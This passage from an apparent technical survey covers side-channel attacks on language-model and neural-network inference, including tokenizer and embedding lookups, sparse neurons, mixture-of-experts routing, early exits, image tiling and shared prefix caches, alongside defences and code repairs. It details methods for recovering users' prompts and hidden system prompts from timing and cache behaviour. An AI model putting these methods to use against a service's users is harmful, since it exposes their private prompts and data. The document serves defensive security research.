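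A few microseconds per lookup can add up on a fast server. Lee and colleagues counted about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1, while their GPU took about 40 microseconds to process each token of a long prompt. If an oblivious lookup took 5 microseconds, the tokenizer would spend 78 microseconds on each token, nearly twice as long as the GPU. In their measurements, protecting the tokenizer with Circuit ORAM made it 19.3 times slower, and the first word of the reply took 3.1 times as long to appear on average.

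Their own design, based on square-root ORAM, tokenizes one part of the prompt while the GPU processes the part before it. With prompts of 100,000 words, three of the four models they tested started replying slightly sooner than without the protection. With 2,000 words, those three took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to start, though still only about 260 milliseconds. The fourth, a small Gemma model, processed prompts faster than the tokenizer could supply them, so it still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on prompts of more than 16,000 words. The protected tokenizer needs an extra 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which matters more on a laptop than on a server.

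This design hides the table lookups but not the accesses to the small buffer in which the program merges each word. Those accesses can reveal at most the word's length and number of tokens. A list of word lengths is more informative than their total, so Lee and colleagues seem too optimistic in considering this information already available from the length of the prompt. They leave a fixed-size buffer with masked updates to future work.

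Protecting the detokenizer adds much less overhead because it does only one lookup per generated token, and tokens are typically tens of milliseconds apart. Circuit ORAM added less than 1% to the time between tokens and used 50 to 68 MB. Every entry must have the same size, or the amount of data read would reveal the length of the word. A developer without an ORAM library could scan the whole table instead. Llama 3.1's table would occupy about 33 MB at 256 bytes per entry, and reading it would take roughly 3 milliseconds at 10 GB per second.

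The full scan, Circuit ORAM and computed embedding described earlier all apply to the embedding table. None of them protects a model that later skips different work for different tokens, the kind of system *SparSEEty* (2026) targets.

### Cheaper changes and what they leave open

A secret or random layout prevents an observer from calculating in advance where each token is, but it does not stop one who can send known text and see what the program reads. Hugging Face's decode table is a hash map arranged randomly for each run, while llama.cpp's is a plain array. On a laptop with Phi-3-mini, Weiss and colleagues succeeded in 58.77% of cases against the random arrangement and 57.51% against the array, so randomising the layout once at start-up gave no visible protection.

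Reshuffling the table while the program runs, or restarting the program regularly, forces the attacker to learn the layout again. The benefit depends on how long that takes. A daily restart would do little against six minutes of profiling, or even against the six hours that Hornetz and colleagues needed. An attacker could also record a user's traces first and profile afterwards, if the layout had not changed in between. Reshuffling so often that the program never reads the same position twice in the same layout would prevent this, but that is essentially how square-root ORAM works. Requiring a password for a local model server would also make profiling harder.

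Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading extra, random rows of the embedding table to hide the real ones. The real rows still appear in every trace, though. An attacker who observes the same secret several times can keep the rows that recur and discard the rest, so decoys only increase the number of observations needed.

Moving the embedding table lookup to the GPU works well. The model needs the rows there anyway, and the CPU cache attacks described here can no longer reveal which rows are read, although GPUs have side channels of their own. The tokenizer is poorly suited to the GPU. Lee and colleagues found that tokenizing there was 632 times slower, because each merge depends on the one before it and different words need different steps.

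If the embedding lookup has to stay on the CPU, the operator can stop other programs from sharing the model's pages by copying the model file into private memory. Gao and colleagues found that doing this in llama.cpp made loading 17% slower and increased memory use by nearly 32% when two or more copies of the model were running. Someone who runs a single copy would mainly notice the slower start. The operator must also turn off page deduplication, which merges identical pages from different programs. Otherwise an attacker could load their own copy of a public model and wait for the system to merge its pages with the victim's.

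Disabling simultaneous multithreading (SMT) blocks the attack by Weiss and colleagues, who cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%. A model that runs mostly on the GPU might lose less. Disabling SMT does not stop a malicious host or Flush+Reload on the embedding table, which works across cores.

The right defense therefore depends on the observer. On a personal computer, looking up embeddings on the GPU and not sharing model pages prevent the most accurate attacks with little overhead. Protecting the decode table also adds little overhead. In a confidential virtual machine, the host can trace memory without sharing pages or a core with the program, so every table that stays on the CPU needs oblivious lookups.

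| Attack | Table read | Observer | Conditions | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Tokenizer's hash map | Host of a confidential virtual machine | Known vocabulary; about six hours of preparation each time the program starts | 91.5% (Llama 3.2) and 94.2% (Gemma 3) average similarity; 287 and 316 of 500 prompts exact | Oblivious map or square-root ORAM |
| Gao and colleagues | Embedding table | Co-resident process | Shared model pages; lookup on the CPU | 94.8% average similarity for replies, 82.7% for prompts | Lookup on the GPU, private model pages or an oblivious lookup |
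| Adiletta and Sunar | Embedding table | Co-resident process | Shared model pages; lookup on the CPU or, as they suspect, unified memory | In one pass, 80–90% of an API key or up to 40% of English text | Private model pages or an oblivious lookup; lookup on the GPU if unified memory is off |
| Weiss and colleagues | Decode table | Co-resident process on the same core | Simultaneous multithreading; shared library code; profiling of the running program | 61.55% of openings judged equivalent in a controlled test, 30.12% on a live agent | Oblivious decode table, or multithreading off |

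## Checking the network for branches and skipped work

After the lookups, the next code to check is the network itself. Most of it is dense arithmetic that runs the same way for every input, but some code branches or skips work depending on the input. Some of these branches are accidental, because a programmer wrote an `if` where a conditional move would have worked, or the compiler produced a branch. They are easy to remove, and the safer code is sometimes faster. Other programs deliberately save time by skipping neurons, subnetworks, layers or parts of a picture that a particular input does not seem to need. Closing this leak usually means losing much of the speed that skipping provides.

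### Max pooling in PyTorch

Many image classifiers use max pooling to shrink their intermediate results. The layer slides a small window, for example three numbers by three, across a grid and keeps the largest number in each window. In simplified form, PyTorch's CPU version did this for each number:

```
if val > maxval or isnan(val):
    maxval = val
    maxindex = index
```

The two assignments run whenever the program meets a new largest number, so they run nine times if the nine numbers in a window are in rising order and once if they are in falling order. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shukla, Alam and colleagues found that the total number of runs depended on what the picture showed, and that the running time rose with that total. Grover and colleagues had already exploited branches in Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, but they needed a complete trace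 of memory accesses, whereas Shukla and colleagues measured only the running time.

Researchers tested a small network with two max-pooling layers on photographs from ten categories. For each guess, they timed the network 500 times on each of 100 images from one category, or 50,000 runs in total. They gave the 100 median times to a classifier, which named the right category in 99.35% of cases. Someone who watches a single upload gets only one timing of one image, and the 99.35% figure gives little indication of how often that would be enough. The researchers' sample code also measured time from inside the model's own program, where timings are less noisy than an outsider's would be.

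Training the network with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the training data, left the accuracy at 99.2%. The noise changes the model's weights but not the code that processes the user's image.

The proposed repair is two lines longer than the original. In simplified form:

```
pair = [val, maxval]
maxval = pair[val < maxval]
pair = [index, maxindex]
maxindex = pair[val < maxval]
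```

The program uses the result of the comparison, 0 or 1, as a position in a two-entry array, so the assignments run for every number. The classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The times of the two max-pooling layers distinguished 45 and 44 of the 45 possible pairs of categories before the repair, and 25 and 16 afterwards. Much of this remainder may be noise, because with ten repetitions the test would count about a third of all pairs as distinguishable even if the times were random.

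A developer should not copy this repair unchanged. It replaces a branch with a memory address that depends on the image, although the two entries normally share a cache line. It also changes the output in two cases. When two numbers tie, the original records the position of the first and the repair that of the last, which matters if a later layer uses the position. When a window contains "not a number", the original passes it on, but the repair loses it as soon as an ordinary number follows. The following version avoids all three problems:

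```
take = (val > maxval) | isnan(val)
maxval = select(take, val, maxval)
maxindex = select(take, index, maxindex)
```

Here `select` stands for a conditional move or its vector equivalent. Grover and colleagues showed in tests that this adds very little running time.

Shukla and colleagues reported the leak in January 2022 to Meta, which developed PyTorch. Meta replied in February that the issue was valid and that its team might make changes, but that the report "falls below the bar for a monetary reward". Because Meta did not promise a fix, a developer who runs max pooling on a CPU should look for the comparison in the installed version's `MaxPoolKernel.cpp`, then check the compiled code. PyTorch has several max-pooling routines for different devices and input types, and each needs its own check.

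### Overlapping boxes in object detectors

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes around each object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, discarding the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeating with the highest-scoring box that remains. The work depends on how many boxes there are and how they overlap. If none overlap, 10 boxes need 45 comparisons and 200 need 19,900, so an image of a crowded street takes longer to process than one of an empty street. The length of the final list also reveals how many objects the detector found.

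Following the usual rules for tensor code, the repaired program takes a fixed number of boxes, for example the best 1,000, computes all 499,500 pairwise overlaps, and masks duplicates instead of deleting them. The overhead should be small, because this takes several million arithmetic operations and a typical detector performs billions. Selecting the best 1,000 boxes requires an oblivious sort. Any later code must process the whole padded list, or it will leak the number of objects.

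### Branches inside the exponential function

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. Several common activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and softmax, call the exponential function exp(x), which the framework often takes from a mathematics library. These libraries compute it differently depending on the size of x. Intel's version for SGX has separate branches for sizes below about 0.35, between 0.35 and 1.04, and above 1.04, as well as for numbers too large or too small to handle normally. An observer who sees which branch runs learns the approximate size of the neuron's sum.

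Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used these branches to steal a model's weights rather than a user's input. They sent chosen inputs to a small network inside SGX, counted the instructions it executed, and adjusted the inputs until a neuron switched from one branch to another. Each switch gave them an equation with the weights as unknowns. They recovered the first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight.

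The same branches could still reveal something about inputs. If the model is public, the host knows the weights, so each branch narrows down the possible values of the user's input. Spielman and colleagues did not test how much of an input this would reveal.

The researchers also surveyed popular frameworks and traced each activation function down to the compiled code that runs on the CPU. The table shows where they found branches or memory accesses that depend on the data.

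| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, no optimisation | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, default optimisation | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro on Linux | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
| TensorFlow | safe | safe | safe | safe |
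| PyTorch | safe | not applicable | leaks | safe with AVX |

"Safe" here covers branches and memory accesses, but not instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they process. The entry for TensorFlow's exponential function is doubtful because Spielman and colleagues also state that the function directly calls the standard Linux library, whose exp they describe as highly dependent on its input.

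When the code was safe, it was usually because it had been optimised for speed. PyTorch's softmax uses AVX, a set of processor instructions that work on several numbers at once. Branches slow such code down, so programmers avoid them. However, the library first checks whether the processor supports AVX, and if not, it runs a version that leaks. Inside SGX, the untrusted operating system typically supplies the result of this check, so it could falsely report that AVX is unavailable and force the program to use the leaky version. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, the compiler turned ReLU into a safe conditional move at the default optimisation setting, but into a branch when optimisation was off.

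A developer can fix these functions by calling a vectorised, branch-free version of exp directly, with no fallback. This version is often faster than the standard library's.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Deliberate savings are harder to give up. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which computes an activation aᵢ for each of several thousand neurons. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's list of output weights wᵢ and adds up the results:

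output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

Some models use ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. If aᵢ is zero, the program can skip that term without reading wᵢ from memory. Most activations in these models are zero, so skipping them can make inference up to twice as fast. In the ReLU models that *SparSEEty* examines, the average neuron is active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model.

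The program's memory reads reveal which neurons were active. In most of the models tested, one neuron's output weights occupy 8 kilobytes, the size of two memory pages. The host of a confidential virtual machine can therefore tell from page faults whether the program used that neuron.

The set of active neurons identifies a token because, in the first layer, a neuron's activation still depends mainly on the token itself. A neuron that is active for half of all tokens provides one bit of information, so 15 such neurons, if independent, could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than Llama 2's vocabulary contains. Real neurons reveal overlapping information, and many are rarely active. A neuron active for 2% of tokens provides only about 0.14 bits. *SparSEEty* therefore used Wikipedia text to find a set of neurons that together carried as much information as possible.

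To reconstruct a text, the attacker runs a copy of the model and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The attacker calculates which watched neurons each token would activate and accepts the first token that matches the trace. Reconstruction requires the model's weights but no access to the victim's service.

Watching 100 first-layer neurons produced reconstructions that scored above 0.95 on BLEU for all five models and all five datasets. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and a score of 1 means identical. For four of the models, 30 neurons gave similar results. Watching up to 100 neurons slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user would be unlikely to notice. Watching the whole first layer slowed it by 33% to 114%.

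When the team watched fewer neurons, some errors were in details that can't be inferred from context. With 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001" in one example, and with 30, "November" became "September" in another. If two tokens activate the same watched neurons, the attacker picks the more probable one, so an unusual date or name is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary word.

Privately fine-tuning a public model offered little protection. An attacker who didn't know the changes still scored at least 0.98 on four models from 200 neurons, and 0.91 on the fifth from 400. Placing the most active half of the neurons on the GPU, where the host can't see them, had mixed results. Three models remained fully readable from 50 of the neurons left on the CPU, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03 even with 400.

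The attack applies only to software that skips neurons. Llama 2 and Gemma do not use ReLU, and few of their activations are zero, so the team modified the serving program to discard the smaller half. A service that runs these models normally does not have this leak.

Computing every neuron closes the leak completely but gives up a speed-up of as much as two times. Oblivious RAM would rarely take less work. A layer of OPT-6.7b has 16,384 neurons, with one row for each, and Path ORAM reads about 60 rows to hide which one is needed. If more than about 270 neurons (1.7% of the layer) are active, reading every row in the layer takes less work.

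An option that takes less computation is to store the neurons' weights in a secret random order and keep the model file encrypted on disk. The host can then see which pages the program uses but not which neurons they belong to. This protects a service only if all its users are trusted, because anyone else could send known prompts and learn the order, as with a shuffled decode table. Computing only the first layer in full would keep most of the speed and stop the attack as carried out in *SparSEEty*. Relying on this would be risky, because later layers also process the token and *SparSEEty* did not test how much they reveal.

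Some processors skip zeros or power down idle circuits by themselves, so even a program that computes every neuron may need hardware support.

### Sending each token to a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores every expert (a subnetwork) for the current token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. In each of its 26 mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64 experts per token, so processing a token uses only 2.8 billion of the model's 16.4 billion parameters.

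There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 experts from 64, far more than there are tokens in any vocabulary. Routers use some combinations more than others, but they tend to send similar tokens to similar experts, so the selection contains a lot of information about the text.

The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, one expert at a time, so an observer learns only how many tokens each expert received. But it generates the reply one token per step, so the observer can see exactly which experts processed each token.

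In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens each expert processed and which experts were used for each reply token, on both CPUs and GPUs. On a CPU, they estimated the token counts from how long each expert ran, using the victim's cache activity to detect when one expert finished and the next began. To identify the experts used for a reply token, they asked Linux to move one page of every expert out of memory, let the model generate the token, and then timed their own read of each page. A fast read meant that the model had brought the page back into memory. This method correctly identified 99.2% of the active experts.

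On a GPU, the thread count from Nvidia's profiling tool revealed the number of tokens per expert almost perfectly. For the reply, the attack identified the experts from the GPU's cache of recent address translations, which shows which regions of memory a program has used. It was 94.3% accurate, with errors mainly when the model used neighbouring experts.

From these traces, Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of reply tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. When short synthetic health records followed a template the attacker knew, they also identified the illness from 116 possibilities in 99.8% of cases. For free text, the success rate was 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones, even with the true expert counts instead of side-channel measurements. The leak is still serious, since random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time, but the 99.8% figure overstates the danger for ordinary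 conversation.

The results for replies also depended on training data that resembled the victim's text. When the team trained on one type of text and tested on another, the share of tokens recovered from the true expert selections fell from over 91% to between 68% and 86%. Noise from three other programs running the same model reduced the accuracy of identifying experts to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU.

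A better decoder can extract more from the same expert selections. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* used gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. A simple classifier applied to each token separately identified 63.1% of tokens. A transformer given the selections for all 32 tokens of a passage identified 91.2%.

This experiment assumes that the attacker knows the expert selections for every token in every layer, in order. That is realistic for someone who operates one of several machines that share the model's work and can read the routing directly. It is less realistic for a co-resident process, which would normally see only the totals per expert. Randomly replacing some selections to imitate measurement errors lowered the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction. The team did not systematically test long passages or measure accuracy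 with only some of the layers.

Running every expert on every token fixes the leak completely. In the code below, `gate` holds each token's weight for each expert, which is zero for experts the router did not select.

```
# before
for e in range(n_experts):
    rows = torch.nonzero(gate[:, e]).flatten()
    y[rows] += gate[rows, e, None] * experts[e](x[rows])

# after
for e in range(n_experts):
    g = gate[:, e, None]
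    y += torch.where(g > 0, g * experts[e](x), 0)
```

The program must also fill `gate` by comparing scores and applying a mask, because writing the weights directly to the selected positions would leak the selection.

For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, running every expert raises the number of parameters used per token nearly sixfold, from 2.8 to 16.4 billion. The slowdown might be much smaller on a busy server that generates many replies at once. If 32 tokens each chose 6 of the 64 experts independently and evenly, the server would already read the weights of about 61 experts at every step. GPUs often spend more time reading weights than calculating when they generate text, so the extra arithmetic might add little time. Neither team measured this. Processing long prompts would not benefit in the same way, because most of that time is spent on calculation.

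For prompts, padding each expert's batch takes less computation. In the tests on DNA sequences, even the strictest padding less than tripled the number of slots. Padding does not help with the reply, where the number of active experts is already constant and the leak comes from which experts are active.

Ding and colleagues suggest running the experts in random order, so that an attacker can see the token counts but not which expert each count belongs to. They also suggest restricting access to the GPU's performance counters and to the Linux function that moves pages out of memory. These restrictions add little overhead and block two of the four measurements by a co-resident process, but they don't protect against a host that controls the operating system. Using fewer, more general experts would also reduce the leak. In a model with only four experts, the attack identified the illness in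 free text less than 10% of the time. But an operator cannot make this change to a finished model, and the designers chose many specialised experts because they work well.

The router's choices also need protection outside the model, so an operator who keeps prompts out of log files should keep expert selections out of them too.

### Stopping early on easy inputs

Some image classifiers have exits partway through the network. If the classifier's confidence is high enough after a few layers, it returns an answer and skips the rest. Other designs skip individual layers, or start with a small model and move to a larger one only for difficult images. In each case, a fast reply means the image was easy for the model to classify.

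*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) tested six such designs. The attacker is on the same local network as the user and measures how long the server takes to answer an encrypted request. In the clearest example, the server classifies photographs of skin moles as benign or malignant. The early exits of four designs recognised benign moles more easily, so a fast answer usually meant the mole was benign. In one design, RANet, 23% of the images formed a fast group in which the attacker guessed the diagnosis correctly 95% of the time. Over all images, the attacker was right 72% of the time. With ordinary networks, which always do the same work, the attacker did no better than chance.

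Half of the test images were malignant, a higher share than in most clinics. If only 10% of patients had a malignant mole and response times followed the same pattern as in the experiment, a fast reply would lower the probability of malignancy to about 0.6%, and a slow one would raise it to about 16%. The observer would learn something about every patient but could rarely be sure that a mole was malignant.

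In another test, on photographs from ten categories, the attacker was right 26% of the time against a design called BlockDrop, compared with 10% by guessing. Accuracy reached 98.9% for one group of images, but that group contained only 4.8% of them. With 20 broad categories, overall accuracy was close to chance for every design. The server in these tests handled one request at a time, and the team averaged five measurements of each image. A busy server that processes requests in batches would give a less precise signal.

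Running the whole neural network for every input removes the leak but loses all the savings from stopping early. If an attacker can observe only network traffic, the server can instead stop early and hold the answer until the longest path would have finished. Every user then waits as long as the slowest input requires, but the server still saves energy and can use the processor for other work. Another process on the same machine could still detect when the calculation stopped, and other customers might notice the freed capacity.

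Language models can also use early exits, so the amount of work can change from word to word. The work also varies with the text in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several words for a larger one to check. Delaying the whole reply hides this variation from anyone watching the network, but the user can no longer read the reply as it is generated.

### Cutting pictures into tiles

Models that read both pictures and text used to shrink every picture to the same square. Many newer ones preserve detail by cutting the picture into tiles, and the number of tiles depends on the picture's shape. LLaVA-NeXT adds one reduced view of the whole picture, so a grid of m by n tiles gives (m × n) + 1 pieces. A portrait photograph cut into a 1-by-2 grid gives three pieces, and a square one cut into a 2-by-2 grid gives five.

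In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) ran the model on a desktop CPU. Portrait and landscape pictures took about 48 seconds and square ones about 110 seconds, with no overlap between the two groups. Any program on the computer could measure this difference by timing how long the processor was busy. The gap was also clear on a faster AMD machine, at 18 and 29 seconds, and in a second model, Qwen2-VL. An older model that resized every picture to a fixed square took nearly the same time for all shapes.

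Timing alone reveals at most one bit per picture, because there are only two durations. Portrait and landscape pictures, for example, take equally long. To find out what a picture showed, Hadad and Guri therefore also counted cache misses, which are reads that the processor's cache could not serve. Using both measurements, a classifier sorted pictures into four types with 84% accuracy.

That result is weaker than it appears. Hadad and Guri used synthetic pictures and assigned each type a shape. Medical reports and chest X-rays were portrait, while encrypted data and technical drawings were square. The running time alone therefore narrowed the choice to two types, and guessing between them would have been right half the time. The cache signal also disappeared on the AMD machine, which has a larger cache. Hadad and Guri suggest that the signal arises because detailed pictures make the attention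 layers process more features, but dense attention performs the same operations whatever the picture shows. Until someone identifies the code responsible, it is unclear whether the signal would appear with real photographs.

Padding every picture to five tiles would make the processing time independent of the picture's shape. On the Intel machine, a portrait picture would take 111 seconds instead of 49, about 126% longer. If half of all pictures were square, the average time would rise by about 39%. Hadad and Guri also suggest a privacy mode that shrinks every picture to one fixed size. This is faster than tiling but loses fine detail, which could make small print or a faint shadow on an X-ray unreadable. Many services could reasonably declare the number of tiles public and put the effort elsewhere, but a clinic where only one kind of scan is square should not, because the number of tiles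 would identify that scan.

### Savings that are the same for every input

An operator who lacks the compute to run all the work can reduce it in ways that do not depend on the input. Pruning removes the same neurons for everyone, so an observer learns about the model but not the user. Storing weights with fewer bits also reduces the work equally for all inputs. The operator could also use a smaller dense model, which has no routing to hide. One with 2.8 billion parameters would need about as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but it would probably give worse answers.

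Skipping work is also harmless when the text is public. If every request begins with the same published instructions, the server can process them once with its usual shortcuts, store the keys and values, and switch to the fixed-work version before processing the user's text.

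## Checking what requests from different users share

A prefix cache usually holds private prompts as well as published instructions. If customers share the cache, one customer can use an ordinary account to test guesses about another's prompts.

### Why a fast reply gives a prompt away

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can reuse them up to the first difference between two prompts. A longer match makes the reply start sooner. An attacker can test a guess about someone else's prompt by sending the guess, requesting a one-token reply and timing it.

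Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on an Nvidia A100 GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 2,119-token opening, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache, a saving of about 0.055 milliseconds per cached token. A thousand-token match can therefore be detectable even over the internet, but one extra token changes the time by much less than network delay usually varies.

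Suppose a clinic's assistant puts every request into the same form, with fields for the patient's surname, diagnosis and medicine. An attacker knows the form from using the same assistant and has a list of 1,000 candidates for each field. If the cache matches token by token, the attacker can try surnames until one gets a faster reply, keep that surname, and then do the same for the diagnosis and the medicine. This takes at most 3,000 guesses. If only a completely correct combination got a faster reply, the attacker might have to try all one billion combinations (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000).

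Some servers match only whole blocks of tokens (16 tokens by default in vLLM). A block matches only if every token up to its end is right, so the attacker has to guess all the fields in a block together.

| Position of the three fields | Most guesses needed | Time at 10 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a different block | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| Surname and diagnosis in one block, medicine in a later one | 1,001,000 | 28 hours |
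| All in one block | 1,000,000,000 | 3.2 years |

Blocks therefore protect a form only if its fields are close together. Two fields separated by 16 or more tokens of fixed text cannot share a block.

Free text is much harder to guess. Addagada calculates that 16 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 allow about 10⁸³ combinations. A language model could rule out nearly all of these, but even ten plausible choices per token would leave 10¹⁶.

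Block size offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to confirm a guess. Addagada's example is a bank's assistant whose prompts contain an account number. An attacker who already has the number can put it into the form and learn from one request whether someone has recently asked about that account. In practice, noise makes the result less certain, and the attacker can't simply repeat the test, because their first request puts the guess in the cache and would make a second one fast whether or not the guess was right.

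### Attacks on laboratory servers

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) recovered prompts one token at a time from SGLang, a serving engine whose cache can match individual tokens. They timed cache hits and misses, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and sent batches of irrelevant requests to clear their own guesses from the cache. The classifier was correct for 99% of single-token matches. The attack recovered hidden system prompts, the instructions an application puts before the user's text, with 89.0% average accuracy. It needed about 111 requests per token, or about 22,000 for a 200-token prompt.

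*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their timing. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those with the longest match in the cache. The attacker fills the queue with identical dummy requests, each containing the text recovered so far and a wrong next token, then adds requests with guesses at the next token, followed by more dummies. Once the first dummies have run, they are in the cache, so the remaining dummies match completely. A correct guess matches just as many tokens and keeps its place among the dummies. A wrong guess matches one token fewer, so its reply comes last.

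Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on their own server with Llama 2 13B. They report success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 99% when the attacker knew the form, but these rates include partial recoveries. Of 180 prompts based on fill-in forms, the attack recovered 56 completely and 102 partly when the attacker didn't know the form. When the attacker knew it, the attack recovered the user's entries completely in 170. In one case, the attack needed 60 requests to find a user's sex, age, weight and height.

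The count of 60 requests leaves out the dummies. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, the attacker must send more dummies than the server can process at once, both before and after the guesses. The server in this test could process 16 requests at once, and the researchers tried guesses one at a time, so each guess needed at least 17 dummies before it and 17 after. Including the dummies raises the count to about 2,100. The attack also needs a fairly quiet server. It recovered less text once there were more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, because newer prompts pushed the victim's out of memory.

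In 2024, Zheng and colleagues published InputSnatch, an attack on structured prompts. According to Addagada, it recovered the disease from medical prompts in 62% of cases, but it recovered symptom descriptions, which are closer to free text, in only 13.5%.

Model size also affects how often the attack succeeds. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) repeated Song and colleagues' method on three models, with the server handling one request at a time. The method found the right token in 92.4% of tests on a model with 14 billion parameters but in only 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. A small model processes text so quickly that a cache hit saves little time.

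### Live services

These experiments do not show what an attacker can do to a commercial service. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such services in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same one. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters. The team timed 250 such requests on each service and compared the times with those for 250 new prompts.

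Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perplexity, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for a model that converts text into lists of numbers for search. Its chat model's cache, like Anthropic's, was shared only within each customer's organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation. Each test cost less than nine dollars.

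Song and colleagues list Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as services exposed to timing attacks because they reuse cached work. But Gu and colleagues found that Claude did not share cached work between organisations, and DeepSeek did not share it even between users, so strangers could not have used either service's cache to test each other's prompts in the way described here.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the leak in its search model before the audit was published.

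Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts from these services. They could not reliably detect whether one more token was in the cache, a single wrong token ruined all later guesses, and their own guesses spoiled repeated measurements. The audit therefore shows that a stranger could have confirmed whether someone had sent a long text the stranger already had, but not that anyone could read other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues expect forms with private fields to be easier targets, and the laboratory results suggest the same.

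A gateway can undo a provider's isolation between customers. OpenRouter offers many providers through one interface and, by default, forwards customers' requests under its own accounts. A provider that separates organisations then treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested this with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. There was no significant evidence that two test accounts shared a cache when they contacted a provider directly, but accounts shared one at all three providers when they went through OpenRouter. The cache hit rate between accounts was 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. At Fireworks, replies were faster by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. Because the prompts were random, even OpenAI's low rate means that one customer's text was in another's cache.

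Sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey contacted OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report but did not reply after getting access to the code, and Fahey reports no fix. An organisation that uses any gateway should ask whose account its requests run under.

At Groq and OpenAI, timing was too noisy to prove that accounts shared a cache, but each reply included a count of the tokens that came from the cache, and this count proved it. Providers also charge less for cached tokens, so a customer's bill could reveal the same thing. Disguising the timing therefore doesn't prevent the leak if the reply or the price still reveals cache hits.

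### A separate cache for each customer

The simplest reliable defence is to let each user reuse only their own cached prompts. Gu and colleagues recommend this because no request can then match another user's prompt. A cache shared across an organisation is weaker, since a junior employee could test guesses about the chief executive's prompts. Thousands of strangers who connect through the same gateway would also share a cache, because they count as one organisation.

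vLLM's cache salt can separate users without setting up a physical cache for each one. vLLM identifies each block by a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the previous block. Changing the first hash therefore changes all later ones. In simplified form:

```
# before
key[0] = hash(tokens[0:16])
key[1] = hash(key[0], tokens[16:32])
# after
salt   = hmac(server_secret, account_id)
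key[0] = hash(salt, tokens[0:16])
key[1] = hash(key[0], tokens[16:32])
```

Here `hmac` is a hash that nobody can compute without the server's secret. The server should take `account_id` from the login. If users could choose the salt, an attacker who learned a victim's salt could use it too. Addagada found that computing the salt added 1.3 microseconds per request. SGLang stores openings in a tree instead of blocks, so an operator can give each user a separate root.

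Addagada also tested this defence in a simulation where a hit always took 5 milliseconds and a miss always took 50. The success rate of three attacks fell from 100% to 0%, but as Addagada acknowledges, both figures follow from the way the simulation works. The case for salting is strong because of the hash function. The simulation is weaker evidence about the real attacks, because it differs from them. Its version of PromptPeek compares patterns of reply times, whereas Wu and colleagues used the order of replies. Random delays did nothing against the simulated InputSnatch, but only because the attacker could see directly what was in the cache, which a real attacker has to work out by measuring time.

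Isolating users' caches slows a server more when their prompts have more text in common. All users of one application may share thousands of tokens of instructions, although Gu and colleagues expect little slowdown because strangers rarely send the same long opening. Yan and Zhang simulated 64 customers whose prompts had the same long opening. At 8 requests per second, separate caches made almost no difference. At 16, close to the server's limit, they increased the time to the first token from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds because the GPU had to process the opening again for every customer.

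Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private text begins, which would avoid most of this slowdown. If 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were common instructions, the server would keep an estimated 93% of the time that full sharing saves. Nobody has measured this yet, and vLLM's salt applies from the first block, so an operator would have to modify the software. Attackers could also still try to guess the common instructions. A company that considers its instructions a trade secret should add its own salt at the start and a separate salt for each user after the instructions.

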